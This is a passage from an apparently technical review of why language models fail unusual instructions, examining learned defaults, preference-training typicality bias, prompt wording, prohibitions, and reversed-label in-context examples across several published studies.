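A habit can also override a condition that the prompt leaves unstated. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, even though walking is normally sensible for such a short distance. The benchmark has 100 such questions in 20 categories, and another language model judges the answers.

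Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of eight models, at 80.3%, and came second without it, at 77.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Models averaged 40% on questions like the rental-car one, which were among the hardest, and GPT-4o got all of them wrong. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so English phrasing is unlikely to be the main problem.

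There are reasons for some caution about Tang's numbers. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs for each of 100 questions. The published percentages are consistent with three runs. Each category has only five questions, and there is no human baseline, although the questions are meant to be trivial for people.

Tang thinks models have learned the usual answers from "millions of examples". That sounds like pretraining, which is plausible because advice about short distances must be common on the web. But all eight models had also been through later training, and annotators who write helpful answers about travel would teach the same habit. Like the Question Correction prompts in Inverse IFEval, the questions also test whether a model notices that the usual answer doesn't fit, and they contain no atypical instruction.

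### Why preference training might favour the usual answer

Preference training could strengthen defaults if the people who compare responses like text that seems familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) makes this argument to explain why trained models give less varied answers than base models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the cause "typicality bias", a systematic preference for typical over novel text.

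The argument is easy to write down. A common form of preference training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. Suppose the raters' judgements combine the real quality of a response, u, with a liking for responses that are already probable:

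r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here α measures how much raters like typical text. Substituting this into the first formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so among equally good responses, probability shifts from the rare ones to the more probable ones. For example, if α/β = 2, two equally good responses with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at about 98.5% and 1.5%.

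According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators comparing responses tend to favour those to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the annotators' judgements perfectly would therefore learn this bias too, and collecting more of the same judgements wouldn't remove it. But typical text may also be easier to read, in which case part of what looks like α belongs in u.

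Preference training can also reduce variety without making a model less likely to follow instructions, because the bias strengthens whatever the reference model tends to do with that prompt. Suppose a prompt bans lists and raters don't care about the ban. If the reference model uses a list 80% of the time and avoids one 20% of the time, preference training almost eliminates compliance. But if it already complies 80% of the time, the same formula raises compliance to 98.5%.

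Raters who do care about the instruction can reverse the effect. By the formula, compliance becomes more likely than the default if its advantage in quality exceeds α log(p_default/p_comply), where both probabilities are the reference model's. If the reference model complies 20% of the time, the advantage must exceed about 1.4α. For an instruction it almost never follows, the required advantage is much larger. We therefore expect preference training to fix mild defaults and entrench strong ones, provided that raters see such instructions. If they don't, the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises.

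The natural test is to measure compliance on the same prompts after SFT and again after preference training. The Resisting Correction result comes closest, but it compares preference-trained models with base models, so it doesn't isolate what preference training adds to SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can make output either more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. Preference training therefore better explains a consistent loss of variety, although SFT could still teach a specific habit such as using paragraphs.

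This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which has no raters. Its training prompts may lack requests for wrong answers, just as SFT data may, but the omission need not be equally harmful at both stages. In Chu and colleagues' card game, further SFT reduced success under a changed rule, but reinforcement learning did not.

### Why most published models can't settle the question

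Developers of commercial models rarely release their intermediate checkpoints or describe their data in detail. Wu and colleagues had no information about the size or pretraining of the models they tested. McKenzie and colleagues privately received scores for a version of GPT-4 labelled as preference-trained and a version without that label, and knew nothing more about either model.

The stages also overlap. FeedME models imitate written answers, as in SFT, but human ratings determined which answers they imitate. Developers often use responses from an existing chat model as SFT data, and that model may have had preference training. SFT can then pass on habits that the existing model learned from preference training.

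Even a clean comparison of a model before and after SFT can mislead about where a habit came from. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational choice) in instruction-tuned models, but left open whether they came from pretraining or later training. SFT might create a habit, or it might bring out one that the base model had but rarely showed because it wasn't answering questions. Failures could rise after SFT in either case, so the rise alone doesn't show that SFT created the habit.

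*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or instruction data by swapping instruction datasets between pretrained models, a design it calls cross-tuning. Models tuned on the same data should show similar biases if the data cause them, while a model's pattern of biases should stay much the same across datasets if pretraining does. The paper concludes that these biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them.

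The same design would work for atypical instructions. With two base models and two SFT datasets, a researcher could train all four combinations and ask each for wrong answers, deliberate typos and advice without paragraphs. The results might differ by type of instruction. For example, correct spelling could depend on the base model and the use of paragraphs on the dataset. Giving all four models the same preference training would show whether it strengthens each model's existing habits, as the typicality argument predicts.

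The label "base model" is less informative than it used to be, because some developers now mix instruction data into the last part of pretraining and recent web text contains many answers written by chatbots. A new base model could therefore pick up a formatting habit that began in another company's SFT data. The base models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were trained before ChatGPT existed, so their failures are better evidence about pretraining on human text than the same failures in a base model released today.

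## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Wording alone can determine whether a model follows an unusual instruction. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 5 to add a marker comment to the functions it wrote. It complied in 72% of sessions when told to add the comment, but in only 17% when told never to write a function without it. Wording seems to matter most for models that can only just follow an instruction, and much less for very weak or very strong ones.

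### What a successful rewording shows

If a model reliably follows only one of two prompts that ask for the same thing, it has the ability to do the task, because the successful prompt gave it nothing that the other lacked. Its failure on the other prompt must have come from a learned default, a misreading or some other effect of the wording.

Success after rewording is weaker evidence of a learned default if the new prompt also helps with the task. Suppose a model can't write three sentences with one, two and three typos, but succeeds when the prompt tells it to write correct sentences first and then misspell the words one at a time. The new prompt supplies a procedure, so the model may still be unable to do the task without one. If the rewording removes an ambiguity, the model may have read the first prompt differently.

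Results also vary by chance. A model that follows an instruction half the time will pass with some wordings and fail with others, even if the wording makes no difference. A fair comparison therefore needs many test items, or many answers, for each wording.

### Three ways to ask for a wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina averaged their published Instruction-Following Failure Rates (IFFR) for Qwen3.5 over three prompt wordings. For the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the first was "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly." The second was "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question." The third was an instruction to determine the correct option, followed by "Do not select that option. Instead, select an incorrect option."

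They report the mean and standard deviation rather than the score for each wording, but with only three scores, we can use these to calculate ranges for the lowest and highest. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, the lowest score must lie between m − 2s/√3 and m − s/√3, and the highest between m + s/√3 and m + 2s/√3. The table gives these ranges for six results, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Chance | Mean IFFR | Standard deviation | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
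|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, FinancialPhraseBank | 50 | 94 | 3 | 90–92 | 96–98 |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 25 | 36 | 28 | 4–20 | 52–69 |
| 9B, RACE-Middle | 25 | 25 | 6 | 18–21 | 29–32 |
| 9B, Rotten Tomatoes | 50 | 50 | 37 | 7–29 | 71–93 |
| 9B, FinancialPhraseBank | 50 | 57 | 47 | 2–6 | 85–100 |
| 27B, ARC-Challenge | 25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 |

The formula assumes that the standard deviation was calculated with a divisor of n − 1. It almost certainly was, because with a divisor of n, three percentages with a mean of 57 couldn't have a standard deviation as large as the 9B model's on FinancialPhraseBank. The ranges in that row also reflect the 100% limit on scores.

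That row is the best evidence of an ability that only some wordings bring out. With one wording, the 9B model repeated the true sentiment for at most about 6% of the texts it had classified correctly. With each of the other two, it did so for at least 65%. After correcting for guessing, the compliance rate with the best wording is at least 87%, above the 80% suggested earlier as a fair threshold for having an ability.

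The three sentiment prompts also give the model similar amounts of guidance. One reads "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment." Another reads "First determine the correct sentiment of the text. Then output the opposite sentiment label." The third tells the model to identify the correct sentiment, then forbids that label and asks for the incorrect one. All three describe the same two steps, so the procedure can't explain why one wording succeeded and the others didn't.

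The 4B model's results on ARC-Challenge are harder to interpret. Only the third wording there tells the model to find the right option first, so if it worked best, the added steps may have helped. The model couldn't write anything before answering, but describing the steps in the prompt might still have affected how it processed the question. After correcting for guessing, the best wording's compliance rate could be anywhere from 21% to 86%, so even that wording may not have worked reliably.

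On RACE-Middle, the 9B model's corrected compliance rate stayed below 30% with every wording. The same model reliably changed its answers for short financial texts but not for questions about a longer passage. For the 0.8B and 2B models, no wording brought the IFFR down to chance on any of the multiple-choice or sentiment datasets. These failures are consistent with a missing ability, though three similar wordings are only a small sample of reasonable prompts.

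Farajidizaji and Raina's scoring probably exaggerates the spread between wordings. They took the most probable label as the answer, so a small change in the model's probabilities can produce a large gap. If one wording gave the true label a probability of 55% on every text and another gave it 45%, the IFFR would go from 100% to 0%. This may be why the gaps are largest for mid-sized models, which are starting to follow the instruction.

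### Rewording ordinary instructions

Wording seems to matter less for ordinary instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* used a language model to reword each of the 541 prompts in IFEval three times. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well became a request for a "blog-style article" of the same minimum length. A second language model with access to the scoring code checked that the new prompts were still valid.

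GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and for 90.4% it passed the original and all three rewordings. The figures were 61.6% and 48.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 58.0% and 41.4% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Rewording alone lowered one model's score by about 29%. The paper's headline result, a drop of up to 61.8%, comes from the same model but also covers prompts with an added or changed requirement.

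These results suggest that failures depend more on the instruction than on its wording. Qwen3-0.6B passed all four versions of a prompt 41% of the time. If it had an independent 58% chance of passing each version of every prompt, it would have done so only about 11% of the time. Some instructions must therefore have been easy for it in every wording, and others consistently hard.

Each prompt received only one answer, so it is unclear how much of the remaining variation comes from wording. Sampling several answers to the original prompt would show how often the model fails even without rewording. IFEval also contains few instructions that contradict a model's usual way of answering, and wording could matter more for those.

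### Four versions of one coding instruction

Tsuchida and colleagues tested an instruction that is closer to an atypical one. Coding agents, models that edit software with little supervision, read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. The researchers added one line to the end of this file, requiring the comment "# @tracked" directly under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed.

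This line had four versions. The direct version told the agent to add the comment, and a second version also explained that an auditing system uses the marker to find functions written by agents. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function". The prohibition was "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment", followed by the comment's position. Each agent attempted 86 programming tasks three times with each version. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

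| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The direct, conditional and prohibitive versions all require the same action, and none of them explains how to do it. Sonnet 5's success with the direct version therefore shows that it could have complied in most of the sessions where the prohibition failed. Opus 5's scores varied much less, and the difference between its direct and prohibitive scores was not statistically significant.

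Tsuchida and colleagues think that agents overlook conditional instructions because they must first judge whether the condition applies. But the direct version also covers only functions that the agent adds or changes, so the agent must make the same judgement there. Perhaps an instruction that begins with "if" seems less like an order. With only one sentence per style, we can't be sure that the difference came from the style and not from something else about the sentence.

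Giving a reason tripled GPT-OSS-120B's compliance but lowered Sonnet 5's. This version adds information as well as changing the wording, but it doesn't make the comment any easier to write. Neither open model complied reliably with any version. A coding model can presumably copy a fixed comment, so the failures probably have a cause other than missing ability. The open models also ran in a different program from the Claude models, and that program may present the instruction file differently. Putting the same sentence directly in the user's request would help test whether this matters.

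### Prohibitions and positive requests

Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, a guide for users of its 2025 models, recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing prose paragraphs (Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text). It also suggests writing the prompt in the same style as the desired answer. This advice is based on the company's experience, not on a published test.

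Prohibitions and positive requests often differ in meaning. "Do not use lists" allows several paragraphs, a table or a dialogue, whereas "write one paragraph" specifies the format and rules all of these out. If the positive request works better, that may be because it is clearer rather than because the model has trouble with prohibitions.

Prohibiting a word could also backfire, possibly because the ban has to mention the word and language models tend to repeat words in the prompt. The model then has to suppress a word that the prompt has made more likely. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who often think of a white bear more when someone tells them not to.

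Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for this effect in nine open models, most of them small or old. They gave each model a topic, told it not to mention a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the banned word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest added texts. By turning off attention heads one at a time, they found that typically 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, showed little or no effect.

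But a model may be more likely to produce a recently mentioned word whether or not the prompt bans it. Mann and colleagues also used neutral prompts without the ban, but those prompts don't mention the word either. To separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention, they would need prompts that mention the word in an ordinary sentence.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a word it has been told not to use. The model completed 2,500 prompts with a single word, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The more likely the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it despite the instruction. It did so in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

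The ban raised the forbidden word's probability on about 16% of the prompts. This happened in 27% of cases where the model's most probable answer broke the ban and 13% of cases where it did not. When the word was originally at least 80% likely, the ban lowered its probability by about 56 percentage points on average. Naming the word sometimes backfires, but most failures occurred because the ban lowered the word's probability too little or barely changed it.

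Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers, where some components pushed toward the forbidden word and others pushed against it. In the failures, the push toward the word was stronger and the push against it weaker. In the successful cases, replacing the activity in these layers with activity from a run without the ban made the word more likely, so the ban's effect seems to pass through them.

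These prompts also test more than whether a model can obey a prohibition. If the question is the capital of France and the model is told not to say "Paris", no correct one-word answer is left, so the model has to give a wrong or odd one, much like the deliberately wrong answers in Inverse IFEval. A positive request for a different word might fail just as often, but Rana did not test one.

Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, give some support to the idea that bans backfire. They describe a deployed system that drafts bids for public contracts. When they banned a certain adjective, the number of times the system used it rose from 11 to 18 and then 29 over successive versions of the ban. They also report that 96% of the remaining bad openings took forms named in the prompt. However, they had named those forms because those were the ones that remained, so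 this figure is poor evidence that naming them caused the problem.

A different instruction worked much better. The model was to write its first sentence, delete everything taken from the client's requirement, and start again if nothing specific was left. Two kinds of bad opening, each previously found in about a quarter of the answers, almost disappeared. But the improvement may have come from giving the model a procedure for finding the fault, rather than from avoiding a ban. Yu and colleagues also often changed several things at once.

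Other evidence suggests that naming what to avoid can work well. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined a companion chatbot whose instructions banned poetic language and listed specific words. The chatbot used these words 9 to 15 times less often than in texts it wrote without the ban, though those texts were a different kind of writing, which may explain part of the difference. Related words that were not on the list stayed common. The ban was less effective against ellipses, which still appeared in 13% of the chatbot's replies to users.

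There is some reason to prefer positive requests, but not enough to treat prohibitions as generally harmful. Sonnet 5's low score on the prohibition is inconclusive because "never write a function without the comment" is a double negative that requires the agent to add something. A better test would ask for ten pieces of advice, once with "do not use a list or separate paragraphs" and once with "write everything in a single paragraph". These prompts mean nearly the same thing and could be scored by the same rule.

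Formatting the instructions differently may not help either. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for newer models, advises users to put instructions, background and input in separate tags so that the model is less likely to misinterpret them. Yu and colleagues found that changing background notes from prose to nested tags reduced satisfactory answers from 23 to 15 out of 31. They used a different model and a more elaborate structure, so their result is a reason to test the format rather than to reject the advice.

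### The em dash in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users complained for a long time that it kept using em dashes after they had told it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would now stop if users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how often models use em dashes by asking them for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. One version of the prompt set no format rules, a second banned markdown, including headings and lists, and a third kept that ban and added "Do not use em dashes." The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words, rounded to one decimal place.

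| Model | No rules | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The second and third prompts differ in meaning, since an em dash is ordinary punctuation and not markdown. Using em dashes didn't violate the second prompt, but it clearly violated the third. Under the third prompt, GPT-4.1 still used slightly more em dashes than the published human essays Freeburg examined, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words. But it also wrote long stretches without any, and avoiding them takes no special skill, so the remaining em dashes look like a learned default that the instruction weakened but did not override.

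A ban that named the em dash reduced its use in all four models, which is evidence against the idea that bans usually backfire. In a larger comparison of 12 models, an instruction to write only flowing prose, without markdown or lists, removed nearly all headings, lists and bold text. A ban on lists is evidently easy to follow in a short essay, but a request for ten separate pieces of advice probably makes a list more likely.

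GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were given the same instruction in the same words, and only GPT-5.4 followed it, so better wording can't explain the improvement. OpenAI presumably changed the training, which may also be why GPT-5.4 uses few em dashes even without instructions. Freeburg did not test ChatGPT's custom instructions, so these results fit Altman's statement but don't confirm it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

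Verbalized Sampling is a prompt meant to recover the variety that preference training removes. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user can then pick one at random, weighted by the probabilities the model gave. The idea is that asking for one joke usually produces the most typical one, while asking for a distribution also produces less typical ones.

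The probabilities may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a simple request for many answers, on questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

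Most of this gap seems to come from other differences between the prompts. When the rest of the prompt stayed the same, asking for probabilities changed coverage at 100 answers by −6 to +6 percentage points. Every prompt in this comparison asks for many answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much variety the method recovers relative to asking for one answer at a time.

Asking for five answers instead of one can show that a model is able to produce answers it rarely gives, although strictly this changes the task as well as the wording. For the trip plan without paragraphs, a user could ask for five versions and check whether any of them complies. This resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the model has its earlier versions in context and can write something different.

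## Can examples in the prompt override a learned default?

Examples in the prompt can weaken a learned default, and in some large models they override it. One worked example raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on redefined symbols from 44% to 69%. Smaller models shown reversed labels often score near chance, so the examples have disrupted the default without replacing it. Almost all of this evidence comes from classification tests, and nobody seems to have published results for Inverse IFEval with examples added to its prompts.

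### Showing the task and teaching a mapping

An example in the prompt can show a model which task to perform. Suppose a model labels a good film review "positive" even though it was instructed to give the opposite sentiment. If adding one review with its reversed label makes the model reverse its answers reliably, it could already do the task, because the example contains no new information about films or opposites. The example only made clear that the instruction was meant literally.

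Examples can also teach the model a mapping it had no way of knowing, such as whether "foo" or "bar" stands for a good review. Success then shows that the model can learn from examples, but not that it had the ability beforehand. Success with reversed, unexplained labels is harder to interpret, because the model may be taking the opposite of each usual label, which it can perhaps already do, or learning two separate associations.

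The number of examples a model needs is a hint about which of these is happening. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, describes a theory on which a model uses examples to infer which task it faces. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of ordinary labels over reversed ones, and is 90% sure of the sentiment of each review. Every reversed example is then nine times as likely if the task is reversal, so after k examples the odds of reversal are

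(1/1000) × 9^k

The probability of reversal is 42% after three examples and 87% after a fourth, so a model that can already do both tasks should switch quite suddenly. We would expect it to learn a new mapping more gradually, though real results are rarely this neat.

### Eight reversed examples in small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. Each prompt asked for an ordinary classification and included one, two, four or eight examples with either correct or reversed labels. Every model had a "semantic override rate" of zero on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't reverse the meaning of their labels.

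But the zero follows from the definition of the measure:

override rate = P(prediction = true label and prediction = reversed label)

The true and reversed labels of a review are always different, so no prediction can match both. A model that reversed every label would have an override rate of zero, and so would one that ignored the examples. Tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because Krishna Kumar replaced each label with a different one. We therefore can't learn anything about the models from the override rate.

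After eight examples with reversed labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the reversed labels 52.6% of the time on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, two datasets of film reviews. That is about what guessing would give, since there were only two labels and Krishna Kumar left out answers that matched neither. After eight correct examples, the model's answers on SST-2 matched the reversed labels only 7.5% of the time. Switching from correct to reversed examples must therefore have changed its answer on at least 45% of the SST-2 reviews, so the model was not ignoring the examples.

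An average near 50% could mean that the model was close to guessing on every review, or that it consistently reversed its answers after some sets of examples and ignored others. Krishna Kumar drew different examples for different reviews but reports only averages, so we can't tell which.

It is also too early to say that these models cannot reverse their labels, because the effect was still growing, with no sign of a limit, when the experiment stopped. On SST-2, the same Llama model agreed with the reversed labels 13.4% of the time after one example, 23.6% after two, 31.4% after four and 52.6% after eight.

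Another problem is that the prompts told the model to "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG" even when every example carried the wrong label. The model could follow the instruction by giving the true label or follow the examples by giving the reversed one, so the experiment measures which has more influence when the two conflict. Testing whether examples help a model follow an atypical instruction would require a prompt that asks for the opposite label and includes reversed examples that match the request.

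### Base and instruction-tuned Llama

Krishna Kumar's appendix includes both the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that matched the kind of label used in the eight examples. For reversed examples, these figures are 100 minus the published accuracy.

| Dataset | Base, correct examples | Base, reversed examples | Instruct, correct examples | Instruct, reversed examples |
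|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 62.6 | 92.5 | 52.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 58.9 | 93.7 | 51.6 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 46.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 39.9 | 78.4 | 28.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 71.1 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 55.3 |

The base Llama model followed reversed examples more often than the Instruct version on four of the five datasets, by 7 to 19 percentage points. This agrees with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM. However, the Instruct version has also had preference training, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may not be the cause.

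MRPC is the exception, but it is weak evidence against the pattern. The Instruct model scored 69.2% there without examples and only 46.5% after one correct example. Examples of any kind seem to have made it less accurate on this task, and a less accurate model will match reversed labels more often. Both versions also received the prompt through the same procedure, so the Instruct model may not have had its usual chat format.

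Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report a more positive result for even smaller models. They tested seven base models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some with architectures other than the standard transformer, and scored the answers against the reversed labels. All seven did better with reversed examples than with none.

This doesn't contradict the near-chance results for Llama. A model that gives the true label 80% of the time without examples scores 20% against reversed labels. If the examples only make it guess at random, its score rises to 50%. A large gain can therefore come from the model losing its default, even if it hasn't learned to reverse the labels.

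### Larger models and more examples

Earlier flipped-label experiments by Jerry Wei and colleagues show that some models follow reversed labels much more often than chance. With 16 examples per label, reversing all the example labels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the reversed labels 77.5% of the time. A model with the same knowledge that always reversed its answers would have followed them about 90% of the time.

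Text-davinci-002 followed reversed examples even though OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so this kind of training doesn't always prevent a model from doing so. By contrast, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance. Krishna Kumar cites these experiments as showing that GPT-3 can reverse its labels, but Wei and colleagues say it can't.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" says that only large models can override a label's meaning. Results from newer small models suggest that this is too strict. When all the labels in the prompt were reversed, the small models of 2023 became only slightly less accurate, but the base version of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 91.9% to 37.4% on SST-2 with at most half as many examples. The comparison is rough because the older figures are averages over several tasks.

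Size also affects whether a model can learn a mapping at all. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues gave PaLM models eight examples of each meaningless label. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter models scored around chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. A small model that fails to reverse labels on such a task may be bad at learning from examples, in which case its failure is poor evidence of a strong default.

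Long prompts can hold hundreds of examples, which might overcome defaults that a few examples can't. Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that this many examples can overcome a model's biases. Krishna Kumar cites the same paper to claim that even hundreds of examples do not easily override label meanings in smaller models. Both may be right if the effect depends on model size.

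Success with hundreds of examples would also be weaker evidence of what the model could do beforehand, because such a prompt is close to a small training set and the model could learn a new mapping from it. An instruction that works only with 500 examples attached will still fail when a user gives it without them.

### One example on the inverse-scaling tasks

The best evidence that an example can bring out an existing ability comes from tasks on which larger base models did worse than smaller ones, such as copying typos and changing the endings of quotations. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, a paper by Google researchers, tested these tasks with one solved example added to each prompt. The main version used a random example from the dataset for each question, and another used the same handwritten example throughout. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the largest PaLM model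 and the smallest (1 billion parameters).

| Task | Smallest PaLM, nothing added | Largest PaLM, nothing added | Largest, random example | Largest, fixed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 82.7 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 40.2 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
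| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 78.4 |

The clearest success is on Resisting Correction, a task in which the model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its typos. The original prompts already contained a few examples of copying, so the researchers added a complete demonstration with its own examples. This raised accuracy to about 98%. One demonstration can't have taught the model to copy text, so the result suggests that the model already had the ability and corrected typos because of a learned default.

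Examples only partly fixed the failures on the other tasks. On NeQA, which asks questions containing "not", a random example raised the model's accuracy from below chance (50%) to 52.7%. On Redefine, the largest model with an example still did slightly worse than the smallest model without one, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have little trouble with this task. As with the reversed labels, stopping a model from giving the usual answer is easier than getting it to give the requested one reliably.

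The effect of an example depends heavily on which one is used. On Pattern Match Suppression, where the model has to end a pattern unexpectedly, a random example raised accuracy from almost zero to 24.4%, but the fixed example had no effect. Random examples came from the same dataset as the question, so they may have resembled it more closely. On Modus Tollens, a test of a simple logical inference, random examples made the largest model much less accurate, while the fixed one helped slightly. The finding that one example stops accuracy from declining with model size also holds only for random examples. With the fixed one, accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression still fell from 2.8% for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest.

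### Examples that make a model worse

Examples also carry information that their author didn't intend. McKenzie and colleagues describe two tasks on which correct examples mislead the model. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, so a model may learn to judge bets by their outcome, which gives the wrong answer on the final question, where a good bet lost or a bad one won. In Repetitive Algebra, most of the examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different answer, which a model may copy.

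Larger models make this mistake less often. The largest PaLM answered 88.3% of the Hindsight Neglect questions correctly, compared with 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

To study a simpler kind of failure, Liu gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight labelled examples and then an item to classify, such as a description of a dog. When the examples included both "cat" and "dog" labels, the models chose "dog" between 51% and 86% of the time. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", they chose "dog" at most 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight.

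The models seem to treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five meaningless words, four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B suggest that its middle layers compute the correct answer and its later layers override it. Adding examples can therefore make a model fail when it would otherwise answer correctly.

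This also affects how we should interpret successes. If a prompt asks for a wrong option and all the examples have the answer B, a model that copies B will comply whenever B is wrong, which is about three quarters of the time. The examples would then seem to have overridden the default of answering correctly.

Among recent experiments, *Absurd World*, the football test with changed rules, comes closest to testing explicit atypical instructions with examples added. Albright and colleagues gave 14 models three solved matches under the same rules before asking about a fourth. With these examples, average accuracy over all seven sets of rules fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. Even the two reasoning models did worse. When missing the net earned points, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 88% and the Nvidia model from 100% to 94%.

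The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Albright and colleagues took the questions for the test with examples from the half that models had found hardest. But this can't explain the whole drop. Without examples, the models got 5.4% of answers wrong. If all these errors were in the harder half, the error rate on that half would be 10.8%, still below the 18.2% with examples. The harder questions therefore account for at most 5.4 points of the 12.8-point drop in accuracy. They explain even less for the two reasoning models, which had answered every question correctly without examples.

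The examples probably did not strengthen the models' tendency to apply the normal rules of football, because average accuracy across all models fell almost as much on ordinary matches (11.8 points) as when misses scored (12.9 points). Gemma 2 27B dropped from 81% to 37% on ordinary matches, so the examples interfered with its ability to do the task even under the normal rules. The reasoning models lost only 1 point on ordinary matches and 9 when misses scored, but they also lost 7 when the teams shot a net at a ball, which changes the description but not the scoring.

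Albright and colleagues suggest that the models weren't familiar with this style of prompt. Another possibility is that the examples discouraged careful reasoning. The prompt told the models to work through the match before answering, but if the example answers gave only the winner, those answers would have encouraged the models to skip that step.

Results on ordinary tasks don't show that examples generally hurt strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that worked examples mainly help strong models get the output format right and seldom improve their reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples usually help with text classification, and help small models most. They raised Qwen3-8B's score on one test of emotion and tone by 16.6 points when it answered directly, but its score on a question-sorting task fell.

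Removing examples can also lower scores sharply. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o scored 89% on one problem-solving task with examples and 5% without them. Reasoning models' scores generally fell less. A gap as large as GPT-4o's probably means the model couldn't infer what kind of answer the test required without an example to show it.

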